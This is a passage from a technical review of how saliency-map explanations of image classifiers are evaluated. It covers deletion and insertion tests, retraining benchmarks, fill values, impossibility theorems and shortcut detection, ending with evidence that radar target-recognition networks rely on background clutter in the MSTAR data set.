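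### Images unlike any in the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out looks unlike ordinary training data. The classifier's score may fall because the missing pixels held evidence, or because the picture is now so strange that the network no longer responds sensibly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes this as a basic problem with both scores.

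Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the network may mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges, and report that this raised the scores of all methods. For the deletion test they kept a constant fill value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

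*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested this reasoning by measuring how far the network's internal representation of each altered image lay from that of the nearest ordinary image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to it.

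Petsiuk and colleagues warn that when pixels are masked independently, slight changes to the image can cause large swings in a network's score. A grainy map, such as one from Integrated Gradients, scatters its highest values over many single pixels, so blacking these out leaves specks across the photograph. If the specks disturbed the network, the map would get an excellent deletion score whether or not the pixels had mattered to the network. The same pixels, restored on a black canvas, would form no recognisable picture, which fits the method's poor insertion score.

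### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The evaluator computes a map for every image in the data set, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a constant, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Since the new network was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. A larger drop means that the removed pixels contained more information.

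An experiment on artificial data shows why retraining matters. Only a quarter of the features carried information, and the evaluators used a ranking that wrongly put all the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early as features were removed, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, leaving only the informative ones.

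This takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of removed pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five shares with three repetitions, which required training 120 networks. It did not attempt this on ImageNet and, like several other studies, used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories.

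On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, left accuracy unchanged until 70% of the pixels were removed. For Grad-CAM and several others, accuracy fell much sooner. This difference does not clearly show that Grad-CAM is more faithful, because following a smooth map removes whole patches, while following a grainy one removes scattered pixels whose values the retrained network can guess from their neighbours. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to match Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a successor that needs less computation and estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings.

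As *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out, a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. A map that traced a tank exactly would leave a tank-shaped hole in every picture of a tank, and a network trained on these pictures could learn the silhouette. Its accuracy would then stay high, which would make the map look useless.

The most serious objection to ROAR is that it tests newly trained networks instead of the one that needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) describes AOPC as a measure of one particular model and ROAR as an indicator of which features matter in the data set. Suppose a classifier relies only on the vehicle, and its map correctly highlights the vehicle, but every T-72 in the training images also stands on churned-up ground. Once the evaluator has removed the vehicles, a new network trained on the altered images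 will learn to use the ground instead and remain accurate. The map then scores badly on ROAR although it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until the evaluator has removed every redundant feature. The result would still be useful to a developer, because it shows that a network can identify the tank from a shortcut in the data.

### The choice of fill value

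Deletion and insertion need a fill value, and the ranking of methods can change with it. For example, the earlier linear classifier $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ has a score of 7 when the pixel values are 1 and 4. The gradient ranks pixel 1 first, because its slope is 3 and pixel 2's is 1. Gradient times input ranks pixel 2 first, because its contribution is 4 and pixel 1's is 3. The table gives the scores before any change, after changing the pixel each method ranks first, and after changing both.

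| Fill | Pixel 1 first (gradient) | Pixel 2 first (gradient times input) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the pixel to black | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 3, 0 |
| Dim the pixel by 0.5 | 7, 5.5, 5 | 7, 6.5, 5 |

When deleted pixels are filled with black, gradient times input makes the score fall faster than the gradient does, but when they are dimmed, the gradient makes it fall faster. The maps are the same in both cases, and the classifier is very simple.

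Picard and colleagues prove the first half of this for every linear classifier by showing that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the lowest possible deletion score with a black fill. They also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods if the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. This seems to be a sign error, because such noise brightens pixels on average, so the map that ranks the smallest slopes first gets the lowest score. The gradient wins if the noise darkens pixels on average, as in the table. With either kind of noise, the best order depends only on the slopes, whereas with a black fill it also depends on the pixel values, so the fill value still determines which method wins.

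They then tested real networks. For ResNet50 they compared more than 15 attribution methods under 11 fill values, using about 14,000 explanations of ImageNet photographs. The fills were of four kinds: random noise, a single value such as black or the mean, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and changes that keep part of the image's frequency content. The deletion ranking of the methods varied greatly from one fill to another. The insertion ranking hardly changed, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the test starts so far from ordinary images that it mostly gives the best scores to whichever map returns the network to familiar inputs soonest. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unstable and insertion was slightly unstable.

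A good fill should remove information without making the image strange. Among the 11 existing fills, those that lowered the network's scores more also pushed images further from the training data. The fills were not neutral either, since for most of them the network confidently predicted some label when shown an image made only of that fill. A network may have learned to associate something with a black square, even though the square looks empty to a person.

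Picard and colleagues propose computing a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces zero activity in the layer before the output scores. These fills gave a better balance than the existing ones. They add that no image can be empty for every network. Evaluators who use such a fill will therefore find it hard to compare deletion and insertion scores across networks.

Another idea is to have an image generator paint in a natural background, which keeps the picture realistic but fails when the classifier relies on the background. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a network that identifies dogs by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the classifier's score doesn't change and the map scores badly.

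Picard and colleagues compared 12 methods under 10 fills and found that the ranking still depended on the fill after subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which had also looked promising as a way to stabilise rankings. A small table in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) suggests the same. It gives the difference between the two scores for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, under three fills. The last column adds the paper's main evaluation, which uses black for deletion and blur for insertion.

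| Method | Noise | Black | Blur | Black and blur combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

RISE beats Integrated Gradients under each single fill, but Integrated Gradients scores clearly better under the standard combination of fills. Møller and colleagues nevertheless describe the ranking as stable.

### Black pixels in a radar image

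Choosing a fill is harder for synthetic aperture radar images because the shape of a vehicle's dark shadow can help identify it. A black patch is therefore evidence to a classifier that has learned to use shadows. The consequences below come from reasoning, not from a published experiment on radar images.

Suppose the map highlights the turret and the evaluator blacks it out. This removes the turret's bright echoes, but it also adds a dark region next to the real shadow, which makes the shadow look longer. The score for "T-72" might fall because the echoes are gone or because the shadow now suggests a taller vehicle. The score for a different label might even rise. The deletion curve cannot separate these effects.

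Suppose the classifier relies mainly on the shadow and the map faithfully highlights it. Blacking out pixels that are already nearly black changes almost nothing, so the score stays at 0.96 and the map looks unfaithful. A map that wrongly highlighted the hull could look more faithful because covering bright pixels changes the image more. An attribution method with a black baseline has the same problem with dark pixels, so its map and the test would appear to agree even though both overlook the shadow.

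Filling with the average brightness would remove the shadow but leave a smooth patch, whereas natural ground is speckled. Filling with clutter copied from elsewhere in the image looks more natural and would test the shadow properly by replacing it with lit ground, but it would not remove the clutter's own contribution, as in the snow example. A developer who wants to know what a radar classifier uses needs several fills, each suited to a particular cue, and should report their scores separately.

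### Maps made to score well

When a field ranks its methods by a score, someone will optimise for that score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* already includes both scores in a training objective. Møller and colleagues argue openly that if one accepts the areas under the curves as measures of faithfulness, it makes sense to produce maps that maximise them.

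Ra-NEM trains a second network that reads the classifier's internal signals and outputs a ranking of the pixels. In each training step, a program picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with black, blur or noise, and rewards the second network if the classifier still gives its original label a high probability. The classifier stays unchanged. Training used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, and the evaluation used 1,000 others.

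On insertion minus deletion, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Ra-NEM produces a map in about 0.004 seconds, so it could keep up with video, while RISE takes almost 13 seconds. Møller and colleagues attribute the weaker cases to the second network, which predicts a map without checking it against the classifier's output for the image and may sometimes mark the wrong area.

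They know the objections to the scores and answer that they trained with three fills and varied $k$, so the method could not adapt to a single version of the test. Ra-NEM also did well on measures it was not trained for. Its maps changed when they randomized the classifier's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between the old and new maps. On ResNet50, changing the label took 16.8% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order and 24.2% in RISE's. These are reasonable replies to the charge of overfitting to one test, but the training only rewards *keeping* the highest-ranked pixels, and all the tests except the randomization test use only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

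Zhang and McMillan first built a method that optimises the insertion curve for each image without any restraint, to see what the score would reward. It searches for nested masks, which keep 10% to 90% of the image, so that the classifier's score for the label is as high as possible at every stage. On ResNet50 it reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. Its maps were fragmented and noisy, and its deletion score was the worst in the comparison.

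To find out where the high score came from, Zhang and McMillan identified the feature maps that supported the classifier's original prediction. They switched off one feature map at a time in the last block of layers, always choosing the one that lowered the probability most, until the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with this set switched off throughout. If $A$ is the ordinary insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score with the set $S$ off, the ratio

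$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

is the share of the insertion score that survives. For the existing methods on ResNet50, $\rho$ lay between 0.38 and 0.46. For the optimised maps it was 0.82. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen feature maps hardly changed any method's score, so the drop for ordinary maps came from losing those particular features.

The optimised maps therefore produced the right label largely through features that the classifier had not depended on when given the whole image. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. In another test, they gave the program an entirely black image and a requested label, and it found masks that made ResNet50 predict that label in 97.1% of cases. Since the image was blank, the classifier was responding to the pattern of the mask itself, much as it might label an oval cut-out a balloon.

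The remedy blocks any search step that would move the network's internal activity away from its values on the original image. The strictest version returned $\rho$ to 0.42 and reduced success on black images to 0.1%. Its insertion score of 0.590 was still slightly above the existing methods' scores, so part of the gain did not depend on rerouting.

Zhang and McMillan note that $\rho$ ranks methods but has no threshold separating faithful maps from unfaithful ones, and that switching off features itself creates unnatural internal states. On a vision transformer, a similar test did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two existing methods, although the unrestrained search still got the model to give a black image the requested label in 99.5% of cases. Zhang and McMillan also found no rerouting on this scale in Grad-CAM, RISE or the other ordinary methods. The result is a warning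 about maps built to maximise the score, and Møller and colleagues report no comparable test for Ra-NEM.

### From an average score to one map

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.139 is evidence that the pixels it ranked highest mattered to ResNet50, on average over 3,000 photographs, when deleted pixels were filled with black. A different network, fill, or kind of image, such as radar, would need a new measurement. The average also doesn't show how much the scores vary between images. A mean of 0.14 could come from 90 images that score 0.10 and 10 that score 0.50, and an operator looking at one highlighted vehicle cannot tell which group the image belongs to.

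A system could compute the curve for the detection on the screen, since this only requires running the classifier more times. With 20 steps and a detector that handles 35 frames per second, like the one in Digital Shield, the computation would take about 0.6 seconds. The curve would show the operator whether the detector's score for this object depends on the highlighted pixels, at least under the chosen fill. The same result with a second fill would strengthen this conclusion. But the curve would fall just as steeply for a false alarm, because covering a rock that the detector has mistaken for a tank also removes the pixels that produced the label.

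## What a map allows one to infer about the classifier

Even a map computed without error, by a clearly defined method, applies only to the image on the screen. The operator wants to know whether the classifier would have given the same label if the vehicle had been absent or had stood on different ground. These are counterfactual questions about other images, and an operator who relies on the map has to infer the answers from it.

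Two of the two-cue classifiers show how inferring a classifier's behavior from its map can fail. With both the vehicle cue $v$ and the background cue $b$ present, $\min(1, v+b)$ and $0.5v + 0.5b$ have the same score and the same Shapley map, (0.5, 0.5), but with the vehicle gone they score 1 and 0.5. With an alert threshold of 0.8, the first classifier would raise an alert on the empty ground and the second would not. When both cues are present, the operator sees the same label, score and map from either classifier, so no training in reading maps could help the operator tell them apart.

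People often read Shapley values as showing how the prediction would change if a feature took its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey describe one common version, the interventional Shapley value, in this way. The description fits $0.5v + 0.5b$ but not $\min(1, v+b)$, where that change is 0.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs of classifiers exist for almost any question about a model's behaviour near an image. The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity implies that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

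A single pixel is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. By completeness, its attribution must equal the score at the image minus the score at the baseline. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8, the baseline is black, and four classifiers give the scores below, with scores varying linearly between the points.

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution | Slope at 0.8 |
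|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Brightening the pixel a little raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, yet all three have an attribution of 0.5. C and D behave identically near the image but have different attributions. In general, one can keep a model's behaviour near the image fixed and change the function further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Linearity extends this result to many features, because a model may depend on only one of them.

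Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that brightening the pixel raises the score, and the alternative that it lowers it. The user looks at the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability that depends on nothing else. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that for every way of reading the attribution,

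$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the map and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. Suppose another user rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.7 after seeing an attribution of 0.5. This user correctly rejects it for classifier B 70% of the time, but also wrongly rejects it for classifier A 70% of the time, so the specificity is at most 0.3.

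The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel and a small range. Second, the family of possible models must include functions that behave in the way under test near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can reproduce any such function. Linear classifiers do not satisfy the second assumption, and their attributions do reveal the model's behaviour.

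Two common inferences are not justified in general. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that made the second inference, treating Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

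### How far the theorem reaches

The result describes the worst case over a family of models. No way of interpreting such a map is guaranteed to beat random guessing, but some may do so for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways.

They first analysed a family of simple functions, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$ the attribution and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and a half of the functions. This seems to require a baseline that averages zero, a condition they do not mention. With $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the functions. Attributions are thus more informative about behaviour near the image when the baseline is close to it. This favours baselines such as the same ground without the vehicle over an all-black image.

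They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, three of them image collections, and tested five attribution methods on 20 examples per network. One task was to identify the features for which small changes affect the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The evidence on images is narrow because each test changed a single pixel by up to 10% of its range, whereas an operator cares about much larger changes to whole regions.

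Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test using the gradient can reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1 for small enough changes to the input. In the table above, the slope separates A from B and C. But removing a vehicle is a large change. The gradients of $\min(1, 2v)$ and $\min(1, v+b)$ are both zero when the vehicle is present, yet without the vehicle the first classifier's score falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion because they lack completeness, but that is not evidence that they do better.

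Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the functions in a family that give the image the same score as the classifier, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels than the original set. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, because the slope at one point does not constrain the function elsewhere.

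Explanations become informative if the trees are shallow, if the function's slopes and curvature are small, or if the developer vouches that the same explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex models otherwise provide no "tangible information whatsoever", which goes further than their definition supports. The gradient still describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, even if the set of possible models stays as complex as before. Their proofs concern tabular data, but a developer could give the same assurance for images by reporting how much the picture can change before the map does.

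### Shortcuts that maps have revealed

Researchers have nevertheless learned important things about classifiers from maps, especially about shortcuts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without it. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations.

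| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped these students, but the conditions were favourable. The snow was visible in the pictures, the classifier's two mistakes suggested that it relied on snow, and nearly half of the students had named snow without seeing any explanation.

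In the second case, the shortcut was an accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examines two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test results. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed that a deep network used the horse and rider to recognise horses, while an older type of classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed.

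Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse". The map gave them a reason to test the tag, and the edits established that the older classifier relied on it.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so software padded the others at the borders, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by padding that looked like plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a program that computes maps for all images of a class and clusters them, and confirmed it by changing the padding.

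*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later used related methods to find shortcuts in models trained without labels. *ViG-Bias* (2024) also found that when the shortcut conflicted with the label, Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with a region known to be misleading (the face instead of the hair).

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map is most useful to someone who does not already suspect a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if more than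 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and normal if the rate was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

They then compared maps using SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Method | Spurious network, tagged image: similarity to the ideal map | Untagged image: similarity between the spurious and normal networks' maps | Normal network, tagged image: similarity to the ideal map |
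|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column shows that maps can reveal a visible tag when the image contains it. The last column shows that they can also raise false alarms, because they resembled the ideal map even for networks that ignored the tag. An operator could similarly see highlighted track marks that had no influence on the label.

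Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle column that maps of untagged images do not reveal an unsuspected shortcut. But by their own scale, the similarity was weak for three of the four methods, so the maps of the two networks did differ. This difference would be hard to use, because grainy maps produce low SSIM values anyway and a practitioner has no normal copy of the network for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the network's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

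They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the spurious classifier, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, and a warning about possible shortcuts did not lower it further. The paper marks the result for the unwarned SmoothGrad group as statistically significant, so the maps did make people somewhat more cautious, but a median of 3 is hardly a rejection. The only group whose median fell to 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept the user names in advance.

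These results are compatible with the earlier successes because the students saw snow in the pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at horse pictures that contained the tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners who suspect a visible shortcut to compute maps for images that contain it, using the label associated with it. But an operator cannot choose the image and usually does not know which cues to suspect.

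Not everyone accepts this negative conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts and proposes a common score for comparing them. In a small test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a white square in the top left corner with cars. On images without the square, Grad-CAM's highest value still fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a gradient map. The textbook takes this as a reason to prefer Grad-CAM. But an operator who didn't know what the corner meant, as the test's designers did, might reasonably think that a map highlighting an empty corner was broken.

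More recent methods look for shortcuts across many images instead of one:

- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions by type of image region and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images.
- *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) finds the training image that most harmed a prediction and maps the influence of its pixels, so the map can mark a cue that the test image itself lacks.
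- Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare a classifier's maps with those of two other networks. One predicts the suspected shortcut, and the other learned the task from balanced data. They then group the images by where the maps overlap.

Achara and colleagues found in experiments on five data sets that images in certain groups accounted for a large share of the classifier's errors. Masking the regions linked to the real task substantially reduced accuracy, which supports the claim that the maps had located relevant evidence. A developer could apply this method to vehicles by training one of the extra networks to predict the type of ground, but would still have to name the suspected attribute first.

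Some shortcuts have no location in the image. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) leaves two data sets out of its comparison of maps because their shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit, are properties of the whole object or image that a map cannot meaningfully highlight. If every training image of one vehicle type came from the same sensor, a classifier could learn the sensor's noise, and its maps might still highlight the vehicle. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) offers a way to measure such failures more systematically, with a benchmark of 130 models that have 18 kinds of built-in reliance, such as on colour or background, each with an adjustable strength.

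### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. To test whether a feature matters, their procedure draws $n$ random changes of the feature up to a size $\delta$ and concludes that the feature matters if any of them moves the score noticeably. Suppose the score cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in the score that counts. The procedure then never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

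$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each trial has a 40% chance of revealing an effect, so five trials find it 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, which matches a chance per trial of $0.4^{10}$. A detector that handles 35 images per second would need almost ten minutes for that many runs. By the same arithmetic, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs.

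Checking every possible change takes many runs, but an operator who asks whether the classifier would have fired without the vehicle needs only one changed image and one run. Running the classifier on the original image, then with the vehicle replaced, the ground replaced, and both replaced, takes about a tenth of a second. In that order, the scores would be 1, 1, 1 and 0 for $\min(1, v+b)$, and 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for $0.5v + 0.5b$, so these four runs easily distinguish the two classifiers that shared a map.

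The answer depends on what fills the gap left by the vehicle, as deletion scores do. A uniform blue fill, for example, would have supplied the cue that the aeroplane classifier of Lapuschkin and colleagues had learned. A score that stays high is also easier to interpret than one that falls. If the score stays high after the vehicle is removed, the classifier reports a vehicle in a picture without one, whatever the reason. If the score falls, the classifier may have needed the vehicle, or the edit may have made the image too strange or covered the track marks as well. A developer can repeat the query with several natural patches of ground and show the edited pictures to the operator, who can at least see what each comparison involves.

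An image generator can make more realistic changes. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, work with one that lets them adjust features such as glasses or eyebrows separately. They use gradients and similar methods to choose which of its thousands of controls to try, then change each one and rerun the classifier. They report a shortcut if a change that should not affect the label shifts the score by more than a threshold. In one example, changing the eyebrows or sunlight lowered the score of a classifier that detects glasses, and some changes of this kind reversed its label.

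This avoids blank patches, but the controls are not fully independent, so adding glasses may also alter the eyebrows slightly. The generator must also learn from images like those used to train the classifier, so it may reproduce the same accidental links between vehicles and ground. Because Chen and colleagues test the classifier on generated pictures, their method suits a developer before deployment but not an operator checking a detection on screen.

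For that detection, the box already marks the region to replace, so answering the operator's question about the vehicle doesn't require a saliency map. A map could still help by highlighting a region that nobody had thought to replace, but the evidence for maps is weakest when they are used to find unsuspected shortcuts.

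## Vehicle or background: the evidence from radar target recognition

For about twenty years, radar researchers have been removing vehicles from images and testing whether classifiers can still identify them. The classifiers often can, with accuracy far above chance. Most of these tests use MSTAR, a collection of military vehicle images from the 1990s, so it is the best dataset for checking the second step in the operator's reasoning, that the classifier used the vehicle.

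### Ten vehicles on grass

Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR images with an airborne radar, and the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released them. The ten target types are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), two personnel carriers, an infantry vehicle, a patrol car, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. Deep networks now label about 99% of the standard MSTAR test images correctly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ATRNet-STAR* that such a saturated benchmark no longer reflects real conditions.

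The vehicle is a small part of each image, and the rest is grass and shadow. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the image size as 38.4 by 38.4 metres and the vehicles as 4.1 to 9.5 metres long and 2.3 to 3.6 metres wide. Even a vehicle with the greatest length and width would cover only about 2% of the image.

The images were all taken on flat grassland, at sites in New Mexico, Florida and Alabama, and most of the public ones come from one location. But the height, density and water content of grass change its radar echo. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out that the images of one vehicle type often all have the same background. The standard test shows the same types from an angle only two degrees lower than in training. If the T-72 stood on wetter grass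 than the howitzer in both sets of images, a classifier could tell them apart by the grass. The details of the collection that might explain why the background matches the vehicle type are not public.

### Removing the vehicle, removing the ground

Researchers often illustrate this kind of failure with a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well until someone tried it on new pictures. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather. The story has circulated for decades in conflicting versions, and nobody seems to have found a published experiment behind it, so it may well be a legend.

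Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the first warnings about background clutter in the MSTAR images to Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and they warned against expecting such scores in real conditions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf add that many later researchers cropped the images, some down to 64 by 64 pixels, to reduce the problem. This makes published accuracies hard to compare, because different crop sizes leave different amounts of ground in the image.

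Neural networks also learned to use the background clutter. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Belloni and colleagues took a network trained on whole images, which was 98% accurate, and blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter, so the network relied on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. For some vehicle types, removing the vehicle did not lower accuracy.

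Training a network on clutter alone shows that the clutter contains information about the label, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Blacking out part of a trained network's input tests whether that network uses the part, but the black fill itself may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

Two other results help to interpret the 33%. Heiligers and Huizing trained a network on images cut down to the vehicle's outline, and it scored 97.2%, compared with 97.6% for one trained on whole images. The shadow alone gave 77.0%. The vehicle therefore contains enough information to identify it, and Belloni's network failed without clutter because of its training. Geng and colleagues avoided black areas by putting different clutter around the vehicles in the test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This is probably the better estimate of how much a network depends on the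 ground, since the vehicle was still there and its surroundings still looked like radar clutter.

### The share of the score that comes from clutter

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, shadow and clutter in each image contribute to the score. They separated the three regions using outlines projected from 3D models of the vehicles. Three regions give only eight combinations to run, so they could calculate the values exactly instead of estimating them. They filled missing regions with faint random noise, because black would have resembled a shadow. They then calculated each region's share by dividing its value by the sum of the three absolute values.

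| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ResNet34 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

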